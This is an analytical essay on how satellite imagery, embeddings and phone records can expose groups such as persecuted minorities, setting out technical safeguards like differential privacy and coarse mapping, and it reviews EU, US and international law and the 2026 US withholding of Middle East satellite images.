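Cong, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *SatMAE*, presented a network that learns from satellite images by filling in hidden parts of them. They accepted that malicious actors could abuse such images, but argued that nobody could easily extract information about an individual from the ones they used, so the images did not "directly constitute a privacy concern". Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models Without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment*, presented GRAFT, a model that searches satellite images for whatever a user describes in words. They argued that it did not worsen privacy problems because the images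 were already public.

### Harm to groups without identification

Critics of this view appeal to group privacy, because people can locate, profile or harm a group without identifying any of its members. Nathaniel Raymond, who had directed the Satellite Sentinel Project's operations, coined the term demographically identifiable information for the data that make such harm possible. *Threat Modelling for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context* (Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition, which covers any data that, alone or in combination, allow someone to classify, identify or track named or unnamed people by ethnicity, economic class, religion, health, location or other demographic traits. A map of thatched roofs can meet this definition without naming anyone.

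The developers are right that their images identify nobody, but the images can still reveal information about groups. Cong and colleagues, for example, list poverty prediction and population estimation among the benefits of their model. Even an error-filled map of a minority's settlements, as in the earlier example, can narrow a persecutor's search without naming anyone. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) likewise argues that synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates, can support intrusive inferences about a group's behaviour or movements even when the records describe no real person.

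Even when satellite images are already public, a model can add to what they disclose because it searches them much faster than a person can. The sharper version of GRAFT uses 1-metre images of the United States in squares 224 metres wide. The contiguous states contain about 160 million such squares, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 50 years without a break. A model makes that search practical, though GRAFT is poor at finding moving objects such as cargo ships. Mall and colleagues released it only to people who accepted an ethics agreement, which suggests that they saw some added risk.

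Raymond's definition has the opposite weakness of covering too much. Almost every census table and land-use map lets someone classify people by location or economic class. The definition does not distinguish a map of roofs likely to fail in a storm from a map of a persecuted minority's villages. Many of the groups it covers also exist only because a model created them. Households with thatched roofs have no common leader and perhaps no idea that anyone has grouped them, so nobody can consent or object on their behalf. Before restricting a dataset, a publisher therefore needs to ask what someone could do to a particular group with these data that was not already possible.

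### Why limits on cameras are not enough

Capping image resolution or blurring faces keeps observers from recognising people, but it does little to prevent estimates about areas. Tempov's wealth maps of Africa, for example, came from Landsat images with 30-metre pixels.

Embeddings make such estimates easier still. Gong and colleagues tested three families of them on 14 indicators in six US metropolitan areas. They fitted a model to a random 80% of the neighbourhoods and tested it on the rest. The table gives R² for two of the families. AlphaEarth's embeddings come from images with 10-metre pixels and Prithvi's from images with 30-metre ones.

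| Indicator | AlphaEarth | Prithvi |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commuters who drive alone | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Obesity | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| No leisure-time exercise | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Violent crime rate | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Median household income | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Petty crime rate | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Using coarser images barely lowered the score for obesity but cut it by about a third for income, although the two models differ in more than resolution. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because random splits make the test easy. When Hendrix and colleagues tested six models on income in unseen states, the best did about as well as AlphaEarth did here, and the worst did far worse. Obesity figures for US census tracts usually come from a statistical model, so the 0.69 may partly measure how well one model reproduces another. Results also varied by city, with an average R² for commuting and other travel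 of about 0.53 in Seattle and 0.15 in Houston.

The images and embeddings are free to download, but labels are scarce. A survey agency that withholds its exact coordinates, or a charity that keeps its list of a minority's villages private, therefore denies abusers data they cannot easily replace. This works less well against governments, which may already have such lists in their censuses and land registers.

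The other safeguards apply to what people publish, share or keep.

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser maps | Map publisher | Locating a single village or street | Aid agencies lose the detail too |
| Blank cells where few people live | Map publisher, phone company | Singling out isolated households | Remote families vanish from the map |
| Delayed release | Image seller, map publisher | Attacks on people and things that move | Slower relief and slower monitoring of harm |
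| Access agreements | Holder of the data or model | Casual misuse | Staff time, and delays for honest users |
| Purpose limits in a licence | Owner of the data or model | Misuse by firms that fear lawsuits | Policing breaches, which are hard to detect |
| Differential privacy | Phone company | Learning one person's journeys | Less accurate figures for small places |
| Deletion | Anyone who holds the data | Later seizure or reuse | No later audits or appeals |
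| Triage | Agency that holds many datasets | Neglect of the most dangerous data | Staff time and disputed judgements |

### Coarser maps and blank cells

Suppose a village of 300 people, all from one minority, lies in a district of 20,000 where nobody else belongs to the group. A map of the minority's share by village would show 100% there, while a map by district would show 1.5% and not reveal the village. But if the group makes up most of the district, the district map still shows where it lives.

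A publisher can limit what a map discloses and still keep it useful by releasing only the detail that a decision requires. To choose eligible cantons, for instance, Togo's government needed only a ranking of cantons, not the finer grid beneath it. The Demographic and Health Surveys similarly limit disclosure by randomly shifting their survey locations, which makes wealth maps somewhat less accurate.

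Coarse maps are also vulnerable to what Masinde and colleagues call the mosaic effect, in which datasets that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. Coordinates make this easy, since a reader could lay a district poverty map over public building outlines and guess which villages account for the district's poverty rate. The publisher therefore has to consider what others have already released as well as the new map.

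An older practice is to leave small numbers out of published statistics. Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023), in *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, cite a threshold of 15 for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's cancer statistics and 10 for California's education statistics. They point out that this practice alone offers no provable protection. Subtraction can reveal an omitted number. If a district has 500 poor residents and the published figures for all its villages but one add up to 488, the remaining village has 12.

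A population threshold also doesn't account for what residents have in common. A cell with 500 residents who all belong to one minority passes easily, although it is the cell that most needs protection. Leaving cells below the threshold blank can also hide a remote hamlet from an agency that would have helped it. People who need aid need to be visible as well as to have privacy, so a publisher may do better giving relief agencies the full map and the public a coarser one.

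### Delays, access agreements and licences

McAmis, Sim and colleagues, in *Over Fences and Into Yards*, suggest that legislators consider delaying the release of frequent images, with exceptions for disasters and rescues. A delay protects a convoy or a family on the move, but it does little for a community that has lived in the same valley for generations. Villages' wealth also changes slowly, so a map several years old still shows fairly well which ones are poor.

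Buying recent images takes little effort. McAmis and colleagues twice ordered new pictures of their university campus, with 75-centimetre pixels, from an American vendor. Each cost about $175 and arrived within a couple of days, and they never dealt with a person. Of two older companies, one quoted $15,000 and the other a minimum of $5,000. Prices that high may deter a jealous former partner but not a government.

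The researchers suggest several further controls, none of which they tested. Sellers could vet customers, as a Norwegian programme does before giving access to 3-metre images. Analysts could work on a remote computer that doesn't let them download the images, or query a service that reports facts such as the number of buildings in an area without showing the images. One of their survey respondents proposed a public record of every request. Such a record might deter stalkers, but it would also show a government which of its prisons a human-rights group was watching. Blurring can also reveal where sensitive places are, as happened when one company blurred only sensitive military sites.

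GRAFT's ethics agreement requires users to obey the law, follow a professional code and state their intended use. It takes little work for the developers and gives them grounds to refuse someone. But a dishonest user can sign it, and Mall and colleagues do not describe any later checks.

A developer can also publish a model's embeddings but not the model itself, as Google did with AlphaEarth. *OlmoEarth* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that the OlmoEarth model's embeddings matched or beat AlphaEarth's on three tasks with a simple method. OlmoEarth did substantially better after fine-tuning, which outsiders cannot do with AlphaEarth. Users therefore cannot get the most accurate results from AlphaEarth, but they can still predict income or crime, because the scores in the table above needed only the published embeddings. Withholding the model also has a drawback for safety,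 because outsiders cannot examine it to explain its outputs, as Hendrix and colleagues note.

Ai2 released OlmoEarth's weights and relies partly on licence terms to limit misuse. The model card for Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1 Nano* refers users to a licence and to guidelines on responsible use. Voxel51, a software company, reports that the licence bars use by the military and by extractive industries. A ban worded that way would not by itself stop a civilian ministry from mapping a minority. The terms are also hard to enforce, because Ai2 cannot recall downloaded copies or watch what people do with them. The Nano version has 1.4 million adjustable weights, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and its card showed 3,590 downloads in a month. The terms therefore mainly restrain organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

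### Differential privacy for movement data

Phone records can show relief agencies where people have fled, but a table of trips may also give away one person's journey. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise before anyone outside the phone company receives the table. A procedure satisfies it if, for every possible output,

P(output, with one trip included) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(output, without that trip),

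and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number *ε* is the privacy loss, and a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. Kohli and colleagues apply it to each day's trips as follows:

1. Count the trips between each pair of districts.
2. Add a random number to each count. Its standard deviation is √2/*ε*.
3. Round the results and replace any below 15 with zero.

Suppose 40 people travelled from one district to another, and someone who knows about 39 of them wants to find out whether a particular woman was the 40th. The exact count would reveal the answer. With *ε* at 0.5, the noise is typically about 3 trips, so the table might show 38 or 43. If that person began with a 50% belief that she travelled, no published number could justify raising that belief above 62%. With *ε* at 0.1, the limit would be 52%, but the noise would typically be 14 trips.

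The researchers used records from about 7 million subscribers in Afghanistan to test how noise affects policy decisions. They simulated an epidemic in which officials restrict a region once a model based on its trips estimates that 20% of residents are infected. With *ε* at 0.5, noisy and exact data led to the same daily decision 96% to 99% of the time for provinces and 72% to 91% of the time for districts, where counts are smaller.

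Each release weakens protection because the privacy losses add up. Over 305 days, the average subscriber made 14 trips between provinces, which gives a total loss of 7 at an *ε* of 0.5. Kohli and colleagues describe this as at most a sevenfold gain in what an attacker can learn, but the limit under the definition of differential privacy is *e*⁷, or about 1,100. In the worst case, the snooper's 50% belief could in principle rise to 99.9%. In practice, the exact tables disclosed much less. A machine-learning attack on them guessed whether a person's data were included with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, and adding noise lowered that by at most 3%. Even so, an agency should publish such tables only for the week of an emergency.

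That protection covers single trips. To protect everything a person did, the company can cap the number of trips each subscriber contributes and add noise scaled to that cap. In a test on data from the week after the heaviest fighting in the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan, the province-level error in the number of people leaving rose from 2–3% to 15–18% with this method.

None of this protects the displaced people as a group. According to official figures, the battle displaced more than 100,000 people. Across the Kunduz test and a similar one on an earthquake in Rwanda, the noisy tables were 90% to 100% accurate at identifying the three areas that received the most people, at an *ε* of 0.5. Relief agencies need that information, but an armed group could use it to pursue the people who fled. Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from one person's presence in the data, but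 thousands of people on the same road would still be visible if any one of them were removed. To protect the group, the company would have to delay the table or restrict who receives it.

Selecting individual aid recipients raises another difficulty, because each decision has to depend on that person's own data. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes a variant of differential privacy for this purpose, but programme designers still have to trade privacy against accuracy. The method has no obvious equivalent for satellite images, because a village's roofs do not divide into one record per resident.

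### Deletion and triage

After a programme like Novissi has paid its recipients and heard any appeals, the agency running it could delete the call records and scores so that it cannot hand them over later. But nobody could then check whether the model had treated an ethnic group unfairly, so an independent auditor should examine a sample first. Deletion removes only the copies that the agency controls. A published map stays public, and a model fitted to deleted survey answers still makes the same predictions.

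An agency with dozens of datasets cannot protect them all equally. Masinde and colleagues borrow the idea of triage from emergency medicine and sort map data into three groups:

- Non-action is for data that the agency has checked, stored securely and neither uses nor shares.
- Observation is for data that it plans to use or to combine with other data.
- Intervention is for data that are sensitive in their present context, above all when in active use. The agency acts on these first, for instance by restricting access or correcting a biased classifier.

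Data can move between the groups as events change. A flood map of a valley becomes far more sensitive if two countries begin to dispute the territory. The scheme has no measurable criteria, and its developers concede that the sorting is subjective and gives power to whoever does it. They want agencies to publish their reasons for sorting data as they do.

The lowest group gets too little attention. Masinde and colleagues say the threats they describe do not apply to data in secure storage, but an army can seize a server or a ministry can demand its contents. The holder can also share the data, as Bangladesh's government did when it passed refugee records to Myanmar. An agency would do better to consider deleting the data in that group.

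### Why deleting the ethnicity column fails

A model can discriminate by ethnicity even if ethnicity is not among its inputs, though developers sometimes assume that removing it prevents this. Suppose officials have long scored villages for road funding, giving minority villages 40 points and otherwise identical villages 50. Half of all villages belong to the minority, and tiled roofs appear in 90% of minority villages and 10% of the others. A developer trains a model on the old scores, using roof type but not ethnicity as an input. If the model learns the average score for each roof type, it will give 41 points to villages with tiled roofs and 49 to the rest. Minority villages will then average about 42 points and the others about 48.

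The model's best prediction is 41 points for a village with tiled roofs and 49 for one without. Minority villages then average 41.8 points and the others 48.2. The gap has narrowed from 10 points to 6.4, although the model has no variable labelled as ethnicity. The model now also predicts lower scores for majority villages with tiled roofs. Using several proxies, such as field shapes and street layouts, would move the gap back towards 10.

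Satellite embeddings contain many such proxies, so Hendrix and colleagues could partly predict the minority share of census tracts using only the embeddings and each tract's land and water area. Shortening the embeddings does not reliably prevent such predictions. When Gong and colleagues compressed Prithvi's embeddings from 768 numbers to 64, the average R² for health indicators fell from 0.50 to only between 0.40 and 0.47.

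Ghamisi and colleagues consider it a major challenge to work out which sensitive attributes a model could infer from its data. An auditor can begin by trying to predict ethnicity from the model's inputs, then compare the model's errors for each group. Both steps require ethnicity data for at least a sample of places, so an agency that deletes all such data can't do them. It can instead store the sample separately from the model's training data and restrict access to it more tightly. The audit produces a new model that predicts ethnicity, so the auditor should publish that model's accuracy and destroy its weights.

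### A survey of 99 Americans

McAmis and colleagues surveyed 99 US residents about commercial satellites. Only 32% already knew these satellites existed. Most accepted being pictured at least as sharply as in today's best satellite images, but 84% did not want such pictures taken more than once a day, and 36% did not want them taken more than once a year.

Opinions depended heavily on the place and on who would have access.

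| Place to photograph | Acceptable to | Who may have access | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 96% | US government | 79% |
| Native lands | 54% | Police | 71% |
| Religious centre | 33% | Other governments | 47% |
| Mental health clinic | 28% | Employers | 19% |
| Backyard | 11% | Romantic partners | 16% |

On access in general, 12% of respondents wanted images to be free for everyone, as Landsat and Sentinel images are now. Another 13% wanted only the US government to be able to use them, and 7% wanted nobody to. The remaining 68% chose a statement that access should cost money and depend on the purpose. Because this was a single option, the figure does not show how many people wanted a price, a check on purpose, or both.

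The sample is weak evidence of American opinion. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of the respondents, 65% were men, 83% were white and 63% were Democrats. With 99 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Only 17 were Republicans, so one person's answer changes the Republican figures by about 6 points. The questions were mostly about watching individuals, such as an employee who has called in sick or a former partner's visitors. None covered estimates of a neighbourhood's income, religion or ethnicity, and only one respondent mentioned the use of AI.

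## Applying the law and controls on satellite images

Coarser maps, access agreements and deletion protect people only if the data holder chooses to use them. Law can make some of these steps compulsory, but most privacy law protects identifiable people, and most remote observation produces estimates about places. An assessor should therefore first determine whether an estimate concerns an identifiable person.

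### Whether an inferred attribute is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without a name if someone could single them out by means that people are reasonably likely to use. A wealth score attached to a phone number is therefore personal data. A score for one family's house usually is too, because neighbours and land registers link the address to names.

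Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, and data about health or sexual orientation. Organisations may not collect, store, analyse or publish such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Poverty, displacement and military service are not special categories, even though disclosing them can be dangerous. An organisation can process a poverty score if it has a legal ground and a stated purpose, and keeps no more data than that purpose requires.

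The leading case on inferred information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read as requiring a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction and held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing a special category of data.

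The same reasoning covers a phone record that places a subscriber at a mosque every Friday, since anyone who reads it can infer the subscriber's religion. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a model's low precision does not exempt its developer. The rule's weakness is its breadth, because surnames and addresses also hint at ethnicity, and if every hint counted, almost all personal data would be special category data. The court has not settled how weak a hint can be and still count.

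These cases all involved data about particular people. A map that gives a village of 2,000 people an average wealth score, or a minority share of 60%, does not single anyone out. The GDPR's preamble treats statistical results as aggregate data, not personal data, as long as nobody uses them for decisions about a particular person. An estimate that is not personal data cannot belong to a special category of personal data. The GDPR therefore might not restrict a map of a persecuted minority's villages, even though it protects the name of one official's partner.

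Data protection law can still apply to such a map in two situations. The first is when the group's share of a village is close to 100%, because anyone who knows that a woman lives there can infer her ethnicity. By the same logic, an ordinary census table for that village would be personal data, so courts may hesitate to go that far. The stronger case is when an agency uses the estimate to make a decision about someone. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If an official copies a canton's poverty score into an applicant's file and refuses a payment because of it, the score has become information about that applicant. An assessor should therefore check which decisions an estimate is used to make.

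Discrimination law fills part of the gap. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had them at eye level. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the court held that EU law on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because the measure applied to the whole district. Such a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone processed personal data. But the law applies only once someone has been treated badly, and only in fields such as jobs, housing, benefits and services, so it doesn't prevent anyone from making a map.

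The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever they work. It would cover a French charity that scored phone users in Togo but not an American or Chinese firm that did the same. It does not apply to national security, and police forces follow a separate directive that lets them use special categories of personal data when strictly necessary. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

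### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it lists as high-risk. It can apply even when no personal data are involved, but nearly every relevant entry refers to "natural persons".

One ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a gait. The ban therefore covers software that infers a pedestrian's religion from video of them. It does not cover inferences from roofs, parked cars, night lights or, probably, the places a phone has visited. Income is not on the list, and the ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work.

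The ban on social scoring protects groups as well as individuals. It applies to scores that an organisation builds over time from people's social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics, if the scores lead to unjustified treatment or bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A government that used wealth scores from an aid programme to choose whom to stop at a border would risk breaching the ban. A single map of roof types probably would not count as such a score.

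The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. It also includes systems that assess the risk a migrant poses, help officials examine asylum claims, or detect people during border control. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision can demand an explanation. Togo's phone model would be high-risk if an EU government used it. A supplier of a map that only ranks districts could argue that the map performs a preparatory task, which the Act can exempt unless the system profiles individuals.

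These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, including those on biometric categorisation and social scoring |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
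| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market in December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities. A benefits office that bought a scoring tool in November 2027 could use it for two years and nine months before the duties applied.

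Suppliers of high-risk AI systems could already process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this to suppliers and users of other AI systems, under the same safeguards and only where strictly necessary. This gives a European agency a legal route to the ethnicity data it needs to test a poverty map.

The amended AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers suppliers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and users located in the EU. It excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The next table applies both European laws to examples, assuming that the user is an EU public authority.

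| Inference | Personal data? | Special category? | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth of a village | Not by itself | No | High-risk only if it helps decide who gets benefits, and even then arguable |
| Wealth of one phone subscriber, for benefits | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Minority share of a neighbourhood | Not by itself; arguable near 100% | Only if personal | No specific rule |
| A subscriber's religion, from places visited | Yes | Yes | Probably not biometric; high-risk only for listed uses |
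| A pedestrian's religion, from gait | Yes | Yes | Banned, with exceptions |
| Tanks at a base, for the army | No | No | Outside the Act |

### What US police may collect

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The main limit on its police is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. The amendment therefore restricts observing someone from a distance only if that counts as a search.

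Officials in the United States usually do not need a warrant to look down from an aircraft. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to look into a fenced back garden from a plane, and that a regulator needed none to photograph a chemical plant from the air. In the plant case, the justices remarked that a warrant might be required for equipment the public could not generally get, such as satellite technology. McAmis and colleagues have since bought satellite images of their campus online, so that reservation now has little force. The court has never ruled on satellite images.

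In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that scanning a home with a thermal camera was a search. The government had argued that the camera recorded only heat from the outside walls and that officers inferred what was inside. The majority answered that a search is not lawful just because it relies on inference. But the ruling covered technology "not in general public use", and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

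*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended protection to movements outside the home. The court held that police carried out a search when they got seven days of a suspect's phone-mast records from a phone company. Such records cover everyone, so police can use them to trace the past movements of people who were not suspects when the records were made.

The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) applied this to aerial images. In 2020, planes photographed about 90% of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. The cameras took an image every second, each covering 32 square miles. Each person appeared as a single pixel, which analysts followed backwards and forwards in time from crime scenes. The city argued that nobody could be identified from a pixel, and that no track could last for days because the planes did not fly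 at night.

By eight votes to seven, the judges found that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment. They considered what the images could reveal together with other data, as well as what each image showed. Most people start and end the day at home, they reasoned, and police could combine the tracks with street cameras and licence-plate readers. They cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random points were enough to pick out 95% of people. An audit found that the company had at first kept all the images indefinitely, though the police had promised to delete unused ones after 45 days.

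The ruling binds federal courts in five eastern states, but it would be hard to extend to satellites. The Baltimore planes could take 43,200 images in a 12-hour day, whereas Vantor advertises up to 15 satellite visits a day to some places, far too few to follow a dot from one image to the next.

The newest and broadest ruling is the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google list every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, longer tracks for nine of them and finally three names, one of them Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Six of the nine justices disagreed. The majority wrote that even short-term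 monitoring can reveal a person's religious or political ties, and noted that the area around the bank included a church. Google had also pressed users to turn on tracking without telling them how often it would record their location.

A police request for all the phones at a mosque on a Friday is therefore a search. The court did not decide what makes a warrant for such a list valid. The case also did not involve bought data, which matters because immigration agents buy phone locations from brokers. In one passage the majority said the intrusion happens when police "demand" the information, and in another when they "acquire" it. A buyer acquires data without demanding them, so lawyers can cite the opinion on either side of whether buying data is a search.

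Even a clear violation may change little for the defendant. The trial judge had found the warrant unlawful but admitted the evidence, because officers had relied on it in good faith. Google may have protected more people by moving the location records to users' devices in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer such warrants, of which it received more than 11,000 in 2020.

The Fourth Amendment restrains American governments, not companies, and gives foreigners abroad almost no protection. It does not apply to estimating a neighbourhood's income from free Landsat images. People can also bring claims under other laws. The Sacramento residents lost their constitutional claim but won under a state law on utility data.

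### Who controls the images

In December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted 15 principles on observing the Earth from space. They cover observation to manage natural resources, land use and the environment, so military observation falls outside them. Some developing countries had wanted a right to refuse observation, but the principles let satellites photograph any country without its consent. They give that country access to the data on its territory at a reasonable cost. The observing state should also avoid harming that country's legitimate interests.

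The principles are not binding, and no institution hears complaints about breaches. They also give rights only to states, so a minority cannot use them to object to a map of its villages, but the government of its country could cite them when asking for the images.

National licences have more force. American satellite operators need one from the Commerce Department, which can order them to stop imaging an area for reasons of national security. This power is known as shutter control. McAmis and her co-authors describe how the department has loosened the ordinary limits. A 2020 rule let American companies sell sharper images than their foreign competitors, and in 2023 the department lifted temporary limits on radar and on frequent images of some areas. A 1996 law still ties the sharpness of American images of Israel to what foreign companies sell, so the limit loosens when those companies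 sell sharper images. In 2020 the department moved it from 2 metres to 40 centimetres for this reason.

The US government has often controlled images as a customer rather than as a regulator. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan. In March 2025, days after President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky in public, the government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a system it uses to share images it has bought. Maxar, now Vantor, supplied the images and confirmed the suspension. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The suspension required no change to any licence, and it did not affect Ukraine's European suppliers. A country that relies on another government's subscription can suddenly lose access to images for reasons unrelated to how it uses them.

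### Withholding images of the Middle East

During the 2026 war with Iran, the US government asked companies to withhold images of the region. The withholding began in April, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported in July that Planet Labs had restored its Middle East images. By November, Planet Labs was restricting them again at Washington's request, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of a New York Times opinion video. Images were still being withheld at the end of that month, according to *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026). Vantor also restricts images of the region but says it is following its own policies.

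Officials and members of Congress fear that Iran could use commercial images to find and strike American forces. This is a strong argument for restricting images of aircraft and air defences that move from day to day. It is weaker for Iran than for a poorer enemy, because Russia has probably shared its own satellite images with Iran. It is weakest for places without American forces. The restrictions cover Gaza and Lebanon as well as wide areas of the Gulf. Images of Gaza and Lebanon could expose Israeli troops, but officials have not cited that danger.

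Restricting satellite images removes evidence that neither side controls. Kelevitch describes how The Washington Post counted 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at American bases. Its reporters started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free European Sentinel-2 images, leaving 19 unchecked. Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels can confirm that a hangar has burned but not what hit it. Iran also chose which images to release and had little reason to show its misses. The count is therefore good evidence that the United States understated the damage, but poor evidence of how accurate Iran's weapons were.

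The same problem affects investigations of harm to civilians. Abdel-Ghani describes a tool from 2023 that tracks destruction in Gaza with European images and sharper American ones. Without the sharper images, investigators struggle to tell what a building was or which weapon destroyed it. The restrictions also make it harder to assess the needs of displaced families and the safety of camps.

Short delays around bases where American forces are stationed would meet most of the security concern. Withholding images indefinitely across the region goes well beyond it. A company or newspaper could contest the area and end date named in a published order, but a private request to a company that depends on government contracts is much harder to challenge. The House Intelligence Committee has asked defence and intelligence officials for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.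 The plan could make the practice more open, or it could give officials more power to restrict images.

Restrictions also lead buyers to seek other suppliers. Experts cited by Abdel-Ghani warn that Chinese companies will gain customers. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan and Turkey, whose Göktürk-1 satellite takes images with 70-centimetre pixels. Kelevitch argues that such measures fall short of independence. Even so, each new supplier outside American control makes Washington's next request to restrict images less effective.

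### Humanitarian data codes

Aid organisations have written their own rules on data. The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes a handbook on data protection, and in 2017 a Harvard group that included Nathaniel Raymond issued the *Signal Code*, which sets out people's rights over information in a crisis. The most widely shared rules are the guidance on data responsibility from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN agencies and other large aid organisations. Under this guidance, organisations in a crisis agree how sensitive each kind of data is there and who may share it with whom.

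The committee's guidance covers non-personal as well as personal data, so it applies directly to a map of a minority's villages or of new shelters in a forest, which the GDPR may not cover.

These codes are hard to enforce because no court or regulator hears complaints under them, and UN agencies have immunity from national courts. The UN refugee agency already had a data protection policy when it registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, whose government later passed their details to Myanmar. Human Rights Watch concluded that the agency had not carried out the full impact assessment the policy required. The agency disputed the criticism, and no outside body could order a remedy.

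### Which controls could work

Courts can restrain a state's police at home, but they are slow: the Baltimore ruling came eight months after the planes had stopped flying. No court has comparable power over armies and intelligence services that observe other countries. When a government wants to find a minority, withholding any labels and lists of names it doesn't already have is a more promising protection than any legal rule.

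Image companies respond to licences, to fines where they do business and above all to their largest customers. The 2026 restrictions show how quickly pressure from a large customer works, but it has served the customer's interests rather than those of the people in the images. A 2007 German law is a better model. It requires sellers of high-resolution satellite data to check each order for the level of detail, the place shown and the buyer. If several large exporting countries adopted such checks, the checks could stop a militia from ordering images of a camp while still letting investigators get them. They would not affect free images, which are detailed enough for most estimates of wealth.

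Aid agencies depend on donors, who could set conditions in their grants, such as an impact assessment before anyone runs a model, an independent audit and a date for deleting the scores. Donors can withhold money even from a UN agency that is immune from lawsuits. Few donors will stop payments to hungry people over a missing document, so they should ask for the assessment before the first payment and hold back the cost of the audit until the auditor reports. Donor governments may also want the data for themselves, for instance to screen recipients for links to armed groups, so agencies need grant terms that let them refuse.
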